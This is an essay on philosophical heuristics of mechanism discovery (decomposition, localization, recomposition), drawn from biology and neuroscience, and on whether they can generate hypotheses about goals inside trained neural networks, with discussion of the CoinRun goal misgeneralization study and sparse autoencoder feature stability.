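# Heuristics of mechanism discovery, and whether they can generate hypotheses about goals inside neural networks

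## Mechanisms, heuristics and learned goals

Heuristics of mechanism discovery are rules of thumb that scientists use to form a first hypothesis about how something works. The philosophers William Bechtel, Robert Richardson and Lindley Darden drew them from the history of biology and cognitive science, including research on yeast fermentation and protein synthesis. One heuristic is to break a process into steps and look for the part, such as a molecule or an organ, that carries out each step. Another is to try a type of mechanism that has already explained something similar.

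Neural networks, programs that acquire their abilities through training rather than from a programmer's explicit instructions, raise a similar problem. Some behave as if they had goals. A game-playing network, for example, may head for the same spot in level after level, whatever stands in the way. Researchers who want to identify its goal need good hypotheses to test, because even careful experiments will not find the right one if nobody has proposed it. The heuristics are rules for generating such hypotheses, though they were devised with cells and brains in mind.

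### What counts as a mechanism

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science took explaining an event to mean deriving it from a law of nature. Biologists rarely work that way. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "protein synthesis" and "mechanism", but none that contained both "protein synthesis" and "law". They also give an example of what a law leaves out. When a cell stores the energy of food in molecules of ATP, the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced is at most one to three. A biologist can know this ratio without knowing why it holds. It holds because the main process of ATP formation occurs three times along the chain of reactions that ends in water.

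Two definitions of a mechanism have become standard. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting set-up to an end state. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and how both are organized. The coordinated working of the whole accounts for one or more phenomena.

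Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate this with the heart. The phenomenon, the regular behaviour that needs an explanation, is the pumping of blood. The main parts are four chambers and four valves. The activities are the chambers contracting and relaxing and the valves stopping blood from flowing backwards. Organization covers where the parts sit and when they act. On each side of the heart, blood passes from atrium to ventricle and out into the circulation, with a valve after each chamber. Other parts, such as the pacemaker, time the contractions, because the heart would pump poorly if all its chambers contracted at once.

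According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), what belongs to a mechanism is determined by its relevance to the phenomenon. A physician who wanted to explain the sound of the heartbeat instead of the pumping would list different parts, starting from the closing of the valves, and could ignore where the blood goes next. So a researcher who misdescribes the phenomenon will probably look for the wrong parts.

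The two definitions differ in emphasis. Bechtel and Abrahamsen prefer "operation" to "activity" because an operation involves something operated on, as an enzyme operates on a substrate. They also worry that describing mechanisms in terms of start and finish makes people think of them as linear, when many respond continuously to the larger system around them. Neither point will matter much for networks until feedback is involved. Philosophers have since largely adopted a less demanding definition, which requires only that the organized activities of a mechanism's parts be responsible for the phenomenon. The mechanism need not work regularly or have a function.

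### Searching with limited means

To explain how scientists find mechanisms, Bechtel and Richardson drew on Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, organizations and psychology. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon traced his interest in how people solve problems to a 1935 student project on public recreation in Milwaukee. One office maintained the city's playgrounds, another ran the activities on them, and the two had to divide a budget. According to economic theory, they should have divided it so that the next dollar would bring the same return in either office. Simon saw nobody doing this, and he did not see how anybody could, since no one knew how to weigh a better-kept playground against better leadership of its activities. Instead, each office argued for more of what it was responsible for. Simon called the general condition bounded rationality. People who cannot work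 out the best solution settle for one that is good enough, and they often find it by heuristic search, in which they examine a small part of the possibilities and use a rule to choose which part.

In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) use chess to show why a search needs such rules. A player with 30 alternatives at each of 60 moves would have 30⁶⁰, or roughly 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, which is too many for anyone to go through. A chess player at least knows what checkmate is, whereas a scientist often does not know in advance which variables matter or what an adequate solution would look like.

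According to Newell and Simon (1976), a problem solver with limited resources should generate candidate solutions in an order that makes actual solutions likely to appear early. This is also a useful standard for generating hypotheses about goals. A procedure that would eventually list every goal a network could have is easy to write, but it would be worthless without such an ordering.

Bechtel and Richardson take from this tradition the idea that heuristics are fallible, systematically biased and efficient, as Petri Ylikoski summarizes it in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*. A fallible rule may produce no answer, or a wrong one. Bias and efficiency are connected, as an early AI program called DENDRAL illustrates. DENDRAL identified organic molecules from mass spectrograms, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. It used facts about valence and stability to generate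 only the structures that chemistry allows, then predicted a spectrogram for each and chose the best fit. These chemical assumptions shortened the search but made the program useless for anything except organic molecules. BACON, a program that looked for simple numerical relations in data, made weaker assumptions and had a wider range. It recovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own measurements, but it could not have found a law whose mathematical form was not among those it searched.

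The bias has a practical advantage because a heuristic's errors occur where its assumption is false. A researcher who can state the assumption therefore knows roughly where to distrust the result. The main assumption behind Bechtel and Richardson's own heuristics is near decomposability, Simon's condition that interactions within subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Bechtel and Richardson warn that a whole programme of research may turn out to be misguided, with results that are only artifacts of its simplifying assumptions.

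### Construction, evaluation, revision

Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, divides discovery into three stages, in which scientists construct, evaluate and revise a hypothesis. Philosophers such as Karl Popper had left the first stage to psychology because they thought there was no logic to having an idea. Darden responded by collecting strategies from historical cases, a kind of "compiled hindsight". The scientists in those cases may not have reasoned by these strategies, but for Darden it is enough that they could have.

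Machamer and colleagues recount an episode from the study of protein synthesis that includes all three stages: construction, evaluation and revision. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and in the early 1950s nobody knew what put the amino acids in the right order. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that they fit into holes in the DNA double helix. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA and not directly on DNA, so he moved the holes to RNA. The bases around each hole would determine its shape, and the shape would determine which amino acid could fit. This was a respectable construction because it named parts and activities that could produce the result, and it agreed with what biochemists had found about RNA. It did badly in evaluation because DNA sequences differed greatly between species, but the sequences of ribosomal RNA, which made up most of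 the RNA, hardly differed. Such similar molecules were unlikely to have holes different enough to make such different proteins. The revision kept RNA but added new kinds of it and a new activity. Messenger RNA carries the order of the bases, transfer RNAs bring the amino acids, and the two pair up by weak hydrogen bonds and not by the shape of a hole.

Darden (2001), in *Discovering Mechanisms*, describes revision as moving from "how possibly" through "how plausibly" to "how actually". A how-possibly account names parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. It becomes a how-plausibly account as it proves consistent with what is already known about the system, and a how-actually account when the evidence supports it as the mechanism really at work. Watson's hypothesis about holes reached the how-plausibly stage but not the how-actually stage.

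Machamer and colleagues conclude from the case that an account of a mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible without being correct, as the holes did for protein synthesis. Hypotheses about goals are especially prone to this. "It wants the coin" easily makes a great deal of behaviour intelligible, but that ease is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

### What there is to find inside a network

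A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and a is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants in many small steps. After training they normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, which is how the network gets from, say, the pixels of a game screen to a choice of move.

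Networks that process images often apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a grid of activations called a channel. A layer may have dozens of channels, each responding to a different pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as an edge or the presence of a coin. Many features correspond to a pattern of activation across a large number of neurons rather than to a single neuron or channel, and one neuron can take part in several such patterns.

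*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for explanations of the mechanisms by which a model works. According to Kowalska (2025), researchers match low-level components, such as neurons or circuits (small groups of connected components), with elements of an algorithm that a person can understand, and then build upward. This language is very close to Bechtel and Darden's. The difficulty is identifying the parts. Engineers choose a network's layers and channels, but the divisions that matter for its behaviour may not follow them. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, therefore makes decomposing the network the first step in reverse engineering it.

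Probing, ablation and patching will come up repeatedly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the position of a coin, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation tests this more directly. The researcher removes or silences part of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and looks at how the behaviour changes. This can show that the network needs that part, but the result can be hard to interpret, because damaging one part can disrupt a behaviour that another part is responsible for. Nineteenth-century physiologists faced the same problem when they removed or damaged pieces of brain. In patching, the researcher runs the network on two different inputs, copies chosen activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output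 moves towards that of the first run. This can show what difference the content of those activations makes.

Each technique requires a researcher to guess in advance what the probe should read, which part to silence, or which two inputs make an informative pair. This again raises the question of where hypotheses come from.

### Reward and goal

Many game-playing networks learn by reinforcement learning. The designers write a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens in the game, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. After training, the network plays with its final weights, and the reward no longer needs to be computed. Whether the network pursues a goal at all is disputed, but any goal it has depends on those weights. The reward is good but not conclusive evidence of that goal, because two networks with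 different goals can earn the same reward on the levels used in training.

The textbook case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When they put the coin in other places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

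On the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" predicted the same moves, so watching the agent there could not have shown which was right. Bechtel and Richardson note that the component operations of a system are hard to see while it works smoothly. They quote Simon's example of a bridge, which is just a level surface under ordinary traffic and shows the properties of its materials only when overloaded. Moving the coin served the same purpose as overloading the bridge, but that experiment is obvious only to someone who already has both hypotheses in mind.

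Several candidates remain even after the experiment. The agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might have no destination and simply tend to move right. Each candidate is also only half of a goal hypothesis, which should state what the system pursues and what inside it makes it do so. The behaviour with the displaced coin is evidence mainly about the first half, but the description of the phenomenon affects the second half as well. A researcher who had written down "the agent fetches the coin" would have searched the network for whatever detects coins. A probe might well have found it, even though the agent runs past the coin when it is displaced.

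## Decomposing a system into parts and operations

Researchers who look for the part of a network that detects coins assume that such a part exists. Any search for a mechanism begins by dividing up the system, and Bechtel and Richardson distinguish two ways to do this. Structural decomposition divides a system into its physical or architectural parts, as when an anatomist separates a heart into chambers and valves. Functional decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, as when a physiologist analyses pumping into filling, contracting and preventing backflow. For the agent in CoinRun, a structural decomposition would list the network's layers and channels. A functional decomposition would divide the agent's behaviour into spotting an obstacle, timing a jump and choosing a direction, though nobody knows in advance whether the network does these things separately.

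### Why each division needs the other

Many different sets of operations can produce the same behaviour. A psychologist who studies only behaviour can rule some of them out, but as Ylikoski points out, many will remain, and narrowing them down further requires facts about the brain. A neuroscientist who studies only the brain, without a theory of the task, can't tell which of the brain's parts matter to it.

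There are many ways to divide a system, but few yield what Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, calls working parts, whose operations help explain what the whole system does. Cutting a heart into equal cubes produces parts, but no cube pumps blood or keeps it from flowing back.

A mistake about the operation can mislead researchers just as badly. In the 1950s biochemists wanted to know how cells use the energy from oxidizing food to make ATP. Following E. C. Slater, they assumed that a chemical compound carried the energy from one reaction to the other, and they searched for it. In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that a difference in ion concentration across a membrane stores the energy instead, and biochemists gradually recognized that they had been looking for the wrong kind of operation. On Mitchell's account the membrane is a working part of the mechanism, though it would seem like a mere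 container to someone looking for a compound.

### When a piece can stand alone

Decomposition saves effort only if a researcher can study one piece without studying all the others at once. Simon compared two safes, each with ten dials of a hundred settings, which gives 100¹⁰ combinations. A thief who tries combinations blindly on the first safe will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. In the second safe, a fault makes each dial click when it reaches its correct setting, so the thief can set one dial at a time and the average falls to 500. Scientists gain in the same way if they can check a guess about one part before they have the right guesses about the rest.

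Simon's condition for this is near decomposability, and a small example shows why interactions within subsystems must be much stronger than those between them. Take four rooms in two pairs, A₁ with A₂ and B₁ with B₂, and let each symbol stand for the room's temperature. The coupling is diffusive, which means that heat flows between two rooms at a rate equal to the difference in temperature times a coupling strength. That strength is 1 within a pair, where the partition is thin, and 0.01 between any two rooms of different pairs. The temperature of the first room then changes at the rate

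dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁) + 0.01(B₂ − A₁)

and the other three rooms have equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from the one for A₁ removes the B's altogether:

d(A₁ − A₂)/dt = −2.02(A₁ − A₂)

Averaging the two equations within each pair removes the strong coupling instead. With Ā and B̄ for the averages,

d(Ā − B̄)/dt = −0.04(Ā − B̄)

So a difference within a pair decays at rate 2.02 and halves about every third of a time unit, while the difference between the averages decays at rate 0.04 and takes 17 time units to halve. After two time units, less than 2% of the difference within a pair is left, but 92% of the difference between the averages remains. Over that short a time, a researcher can study pair A almost as if pair B did not exist. Over a longer time pair B matters, but only through its average, so one thermometer per pair is enough.

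If the weak coupling rises to 0.5, the two rates become 3 and 2. Heat then crosses between pairs almost as fast as it spreads within one, so pair B affects pair A before A has settled. The building still has thin and thick walls, but studying one pair alone would give the wrong answer from the start.

Scientists rarely know beforehand how strongly a system's parts are coupled, so they assume near decomposability and find out later whether they were right. *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023) observes that much of neuroscience works this way, including brain damage studies and functional MRI studies.

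### Fermentation

Bechtel and Richardson trace how this assumption fared in research on alcoholic fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Bechtel (1986) describes the chemistry in more detail in *Building Interlevel Theories*.

In 1897 Eduard Buchner accidentally produced fermentation in juice extracted from yeast. Louis Pasteur and others had held that only living cells could ferment. Buchner concluded that a single enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up, carried out the whole process, and called it zymase. Bechtel and Richardson call such a hypothesis a direct localization because it assigns a whole capacity to one part. The hypothesis was an advance because it let chemists study fermentation outside the cell, but it didn't explain how sugar becomes alcohol.

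One problem with the juice was that its rate of fermentation dropped sharply after a few minutes. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young showed that zymase needed a coenzyme, a separate substance that survived heating. They also found that adding phosphate temporarily sped the reaction up again, and that the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate added. What Buchner had called zymase was therefore the work of several components. Others had already argued that fermentation required many enzymes, but they had tied the idea to an older theory that living matter was a special substance, and Buchner's side rejected both.

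Biochemists now looked for a sequence of reactions. To test which substances belonged in it, they adopted the maxim that an intermediate must ferment as quickly as sugar. Harden and Young found that the added phosphate ended up in hexosediphosphate, a sugar carrying two phosphate groups, and that this compound fermented very slowly. They took it for a by-product, although it is a central intermediate. It fermented slowly because making the extract had destroyed enzymes that act on it. The maxim assumes that a step works as well in an extract as in the cell. It also assumes a simple chain of breakdown reactions, and Bechtel points out that it can mislead when the system is more complicated.

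In 1914 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a complete sequence from sugar to alcohol by way of methylglyoxal, a compound without phosphate. They relied partly on what chemists knew about how sugar breaks down outside living things. Living yeast could not ferment methylglyoxal, so it too failed the maxim, but this time experimenters blamed the failure on adding the substance from outside. They could have explained hexosediphosphate's failure similarly. The scheme was well regarded for twenty years, but it was wrong. It was a good how-possibly account because every step was chemically possible, but the lack of gaps did not show that yeast used those steps.

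The correction came from research on muscle, which breaks down sugar by nearly the same reactions. Gustav Embden knew that working muscle releases phosphoric acid and suspected that phosphate compounds belonged in the main sequence. In 1933 he and his colleagues replaced Neuberg and Kerb's intermediates with versions that carried phosphate. Other laboratories had already published much of the evidence but interpreted it in more traditional ways. One had identified a key intermediate and dismissed it as a side product. Embden was partly mistaken about his clue, because most of the phosphate that muscle releases comes from other compounds, including ATP.

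Otto Meyerhof worked out what the phosphate was for. The cell uses ATP to attach phosphate to sugar at the start, and later reactions pass phosphate back to make more ATP. Another molecule, NAD, picks up hydrogen at one step, gives it up at a later one, and can then be reused at the earlier step. Early reactions therefore depend on late ones. Bechtel notes that following these carriers reveals loops between distant parts of fermentation, which textbooks draw as a line from glucose to alcohol with the carriers at the side.

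A mutant yeast shows why the loops matter. ATP both starts the pathway and is produced by it, so the pathway can drive itself too fast. Normal yeast has a negative feedback that slows the first steps. The mutant lacks this feedback, and although the rest of its pathway is intact and it has plenty of glucose, the early products pile up and it does not grow. This could not have been predicted from a complete list of the pathway's enzymes.

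Other biochemists discovered cycles when they could not extend a linear series of reactions. Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, describes how Thorsten Thunberg arranged a series of acids so that each could turn into the next, starting from succinic acid. He got stuck at acetic acid because removing two more hydrogen atoms would not have produced any known compound. In 1920 he proposed that two molecules of acetic acid join to make succinic acid, which closed the series into a cycle. The details were wrong, and Hans Krebs and William Johnson replaced them in 1937 with what became known as the Krebs cycle. Thunberg's move is still worth copying, because when a sequence has no plausible next step, its last product may feed back into an earlier step.

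### Does decomposition fail in the brain?

The enzymes of fermentation interact in loops, but chemists could still separate them and learn what each one does. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience do not identify such parts. They define mechanistic explanation as decomposing a system and localizing operations in its parts, and they point to explanations that do neither. Graph-theoretic explanations, for example, describe the brain as a network of nodes and links and rely on the pattern of the whole network, without assigning an operation to each node. Silberstein and Chemero conclude that philosophers must either stretch the notion of mechanistic explanation to cover such cases or admit that biology contains explanations of another sort.

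A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, presents this choice as a dilemma. In most complex biological systems, it argues, what a part does depends on its context and on constraints from the whole, and this dependence is real, not an artifact of the models. If mechanists insist on decomposition and localization, their account fails in crucial cases, but if they give these up, little remains to distinguish a mechanistic explanation from any other causal or dynamical one.

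Bechtel argues that after decomposing a system, scientists must also recompose it. They put the parts and operations back together, in thought or in a mathematical model, to find out whether the organized whole would produce the phenomenon. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, illustrates this with the daily rhythms that animals maintain even in constant darkness.

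Researchers studying mammals traced these rhythms to the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region above the point where the optic nerves meet. This located the clock, but evidence about how such a clock works came from fruit flies. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer identified a gene, *per*, in which mutations shortened, lengthened or abolished the rhythm. Later work showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein, PER, both rise and fall once a day, with the protein about eight hours behind. Researchers also found PER in the cell nucleus, where the gene is. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash proposed that PER enters the nucleus and inhibits its own gene. As the protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again and a new cycle begins.

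It is hard to tell just by picturing this loop whether it would keep oscillating, because the swings might shrink until the protein settled at a constant level. Albert Goldbeter wrote differential equations for the operations and showed that, with biologically plausible parameter values, the oscillations would continue.

Recomposition also corrected what researchers had learned from isolated cells. In a 1995 study, David Welsh and colleagues kept neurons from the suprachiasmatic nucleus dispersed in a dish and found that their periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. Whole animals keep much closer to 24 hours, so the neurons must adjust to one another, and the evidence suggests they do so through chemical signals. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that studies of single neurons gave only a first approximation. Biologists now use models to assess which patterns of connection among the neurons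 could synchronize them.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from context-dependence alone that decomposition must fail, which *Getting over Atomism* criticizes as the "holist inference". It also partly answers the charge of triviality, because Goldbeter's equations describe the concentrations of particular molecules and the reactions between them. A model with no such correspondence to parts and operations would not count as mechanistic, however well it fitted the data.

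But the reply depends on whether the causal laws governing each part stay the same when the part is inside the whole, which near decomposability does not capture. White (2016) makes this point in *Decomposing complexity*, and argues that Bechtel and Richardson make too much of feedback. In the four-room example, with the weak coupling at 0.5, the system is no longer nearly decomposable, but every wall still conducts heat by the same rule. Someone who had measured each wall separately could therefore calculate how the whole building behaves. The calculation would fail if the walls conducted differently inside the building. White thinks biochemical pathways may often be like that, because their local laws are very sensitive to context. If so, Silberstein and Chemero's worry still applies to those systems, regardless of feedback.

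### The parts of a network

Neural networks fully meet White's requirement at the level of single neurons, since each trained neuron applies the same function to whatever it receives. Recomposition is also trivial, since it just means running the network. But a list of neurons and weights explains almost nothing about why an agent runs past a coin. Even when the function of every neuron is known, a network can lack a division into parts that a person can understand.

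The divisions that engineers build into a network are not much help in finding its subsystems. In a simple network of the kind described earlier, every connection runs from one layer to the next, and neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other. A nearly decomposable system has the opposite pattern, with most interaction occurring inside its subsystems. If such a network has subsystems, they probably cut across its layers. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, single neurons and attention heads, the components of language models that move information between positions in a text, often fail to match any clear role either. Many researchers suspect that features overlap across neurons because networks store more features than they have neurons.

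A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such patterns. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder learns to approximate it as a sum:

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here c is a constant and each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons. The z's measure how strongly each pattern is present, and they change with every input. Training rewards a close approximation but allows only a few of the z's to differ from zero at once. In a common version, called TopK, the autoencoder keeps the k largest z's and sets the rest to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a given z large and try to label its direction, for instance as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size, m.

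Assuming sparsity in a neural network helps in much the same way as assuming near decomposability in biology. If only a few features matter for any one input, a person can examine them one at a time.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Increasing the dictionary size often splits a single feature into several narrower ones, and the method provides no criterion for choosing between the versions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that this is a problem only for someone who expects a network to have one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real division of the body, and the best choice depends on what they want to explain or control.

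That is a reasonable defence of coarse and fine dictionaries, but it does not cover every disagreement between dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The network, the researchers' purpose and the size of the dictionary were the same each time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

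Smaller dictionaries are much more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a 15-feature dictionary for a reasoning model and retrained it with five seeds. It paired up features between every two runs and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three larger dictionary sizes.

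| Features in the dictionary | Share matched across seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The studies used different models and settings, so the trend across the whole table is only rough. Although the percentage of features with a match falls as dictionaries grow, the number of matches rises, from 470 in the dictionary of 512 features to 17,856 in the dictionary of 32,768. A larger dictionary therefore finds many more repeatable features, but also many that another run would not find.

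Sparsity matters at least as much as size. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when the autoencoder could use 64 at once, about 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. The paper also uses six statistics from a single run to predict which features are stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the statistics together rank the stable one higher about 87% of the time, so a researcher can get a fair idea of which features to trust without training the autoencoder again.

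*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that longer training raises the share of stable features by less and less, and that some features remain unstable. In a control experiment, the stable share collapsed for autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights. This suggests that agreement between runs reflects something the model learned, and is not just a product of the autoencoder. According to the paper, however, unstable features can also attract plausible explanations, so anyone who finds a feature that looks like a representation of a goal should check that it comes back with another seed before building a hypothesis on it.

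### Dividing the weights

Even a stable feature is only half of what a mechanism needs. It describes information that is present in the activations, whereas the weights do the work of producing and using that information. Several recent methods therefore decompose the weights. They write the network's weights W as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and look for components such that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Earlier researchers had interpreted individual weights or applied standard ways of factorizing a matrix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that seeks the shortest description of the network's mechanisms, which favours components that are simple and few at a time.

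*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops this into adversarial parameter decomposition. Its main requirement is that removing any combination of the components an input does not need, not just all of them together, leaves the output unchanged. This should prevent feature splitting. Suppose, for example, that a network has a general computation for animals, A, and additions for cats and dogs, C and D, so that W = A + C + D. A split decomposition might have one component A + C for cats and another A + D for dogs, which would require a third component, −A, to cancel the extra A. For a picture of a cat, removing both the dog component and −A leaves A + C, which does not change the output. But removing only −A leaves A counted twice, which does change it. The split decomposition therefore fails the requirement, which the division into A, C and D meets.

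*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes, however, that a matrix of weights generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which components the model uses. It proposes decomposing weights and activations together and describing each component by the features it reads and writes, much as biochemists describe an enzyme by what it acts on and what it produces. Structural and functional decomposition constrain each other in this method, as they did in the study of muscle.

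But the activations depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. A researcher who recorded activations only on CoinRun's training levels would have little reason to separate a component that responds to the coin from one that responds to the end of the level.

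## Localizing an operation in a part

A researcher who has found a component that responds to the coin still has to say what it does. Localization is the hypothesis that a certain part carries out a certain operation, for example that this component works out where the coin is. Ylikoski calls this a hypothetical identification. The researcher supposes that the component is what finds the coin, and then tests the predictions that follow: the component should respond to the coin wherever the coin is, and an agent without the component should lose track of the coin. McCauley and Bechtel (2001), in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory*, argue that both supporters and opponents of reducing psychology to neuroscience have exaggerated how much such identifications simplify theories and overlooked how much research they prompt.

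Buchner's hypothesis that zymase carried out all of fermentation was a direct localization. A complex localization divides a capacity like fermentation into operations and assigns each to a part.

### Phrenology

Franz Joseph Gall, the physician who founded phrenology around 1800, proposed a set of direct localizations. He divided the mind into 27 faculties, including verbal memory, destructiveness and physical love, and assigned each its own organ in the brain. He assumed that a stronger faculty had a larger organ and that the skull followed the shape of the brain, so he looked for the organs by comparing the heads of people with unusual talents or deficits.

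The skull turned out to be a poor guide, and Gall's map was wrong. But even if he had been right about verbal memory, he would have known which part of the brain remembers words, but not how it stores or retrieves them. As Ylikoski explains, a successful direct localization identifies what produces an effect but not how, so we still have to explain how that part works.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and picks out the few whose only problem is their video output. The damage in these machines overlaps at the video card. She concludes, correctly, that a computer needs its video card to run the monitor, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

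Complex localization is an attempt to answer that further question. Bechtel (2002) writes in *Aligning Multiple Research Techniques in Cognitive Neuroscience* that modern researchers differ from phrenologists because they localize component operations and not whole mental tasks. He quotes the neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez, who wrote that there is no "tennis forehand area" to be discovered. A forehand takes many operations, such as tracking the ball and timing the swing, and most of them probably serve other tasks too.

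### What a failed localization can teach

Ylikoski reports Bechtel's view that a localization may be more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* recounts a good example from the study of vision. In 1881 Hermann Munk localized basic visual processing in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, because damage there impaired animals' sight. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in this region, which seemed only to distinguish edges. Seeing requires more than distinguishing edges, so the remaining operations had to happen elsewhere. Researchers looked further forward in the brain and found areas that responded to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects.

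Munk's hypothesis was simple enough that its failure showed what was missing. Ylikoski gives the same reason for starting with simple hypotheses. A complicated one can fail in so many ways that it is hard to tell what went wrong.

In *The New Phrenology* (2001), the psychologist William Uttal attacked the localization of cognitive processes. He pointed out that nobody had settled whether the mind has separable modules. If it has none, researchers could go on replacing one failed localization with another forever. Bechtel's reply, *Decomposing the brain* (2002), concedes that current decompositions are probably too simple and often incorrect, but argues that the field will succeed by proposing and revising them.

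This advice is a reasonable starting point, but it includes no rule for when to stop, because a researcher can always blame a failure on having divided the task wrongly or not finely enough. If failures continue, though, Ylikoski allows that researchers may have misdescribed the phenomenon or, as a last resort, may have to give up the idea that the system is modular.

Karl Lashley's work on memory suggests what evidence for that last step would look like. He held that, outside the areas for basic sensation and movement, an animal's performance declined in proportion to how much cortex it lost, and that losing a specific part did not cause a specific deficit. Anyone who claims to have localized an operation should therefore compare damage to the chosen part with equal damage elsewhere, which is much easier to do in a neural network than in an animal.

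Localization requires less than its critics often suppose, so some apparent failures to localize an operation are not failures. Ylikoski points out that an operation can be spread over several separate regions, and that one region can contribute to many different processes. The processing need not run linearly from input to output either, although a linear process is easier to analyse. On his account, localization does require parts whose operations make sense when studied in isolation.

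Bechtel later relaxed even this requirement, because the brain has as many backward connections between the supposed stages of processing as forward ones, and what a region does can vary substantially with its interactions. He would still localize operations in regions, but he thought a description of a region's operation should include what the rest of the system is doing at the time.

### Inferring an operation from damage

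The oldest way to test a localization is to see what happens when the part is missing. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of his patient Leborgne, who had lost articulate speech, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and concluded that this area produces articulate speech. Bechtel objects that the evidence showed only that speech depends on the area, not which operation in speech the area performs. Similarly, destroying the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, causes blindness, but doing so reveals almost nothing about what its cells do.

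Researchers can learn more by examining which abilities survive the loss of a part. A surgeon removed the hippocampus of a patient, H.M., to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could still recall events from many years before the surgery, so the hippocampus could not be where the brain keeps old memories. He could not form new ones, which suggested that the hippocampus helps to encode them. He had also lost his memories of the last few years before the surgery, which suggested that encoding takes a long time to finish. These observations narrowed down what the hippocampus does but did not settle it, and other researchers think it mainly encodes spatial information.

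Nobody can look up the right answer about how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. A separate team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections in enough detail for a simulation to run the original Atari games.

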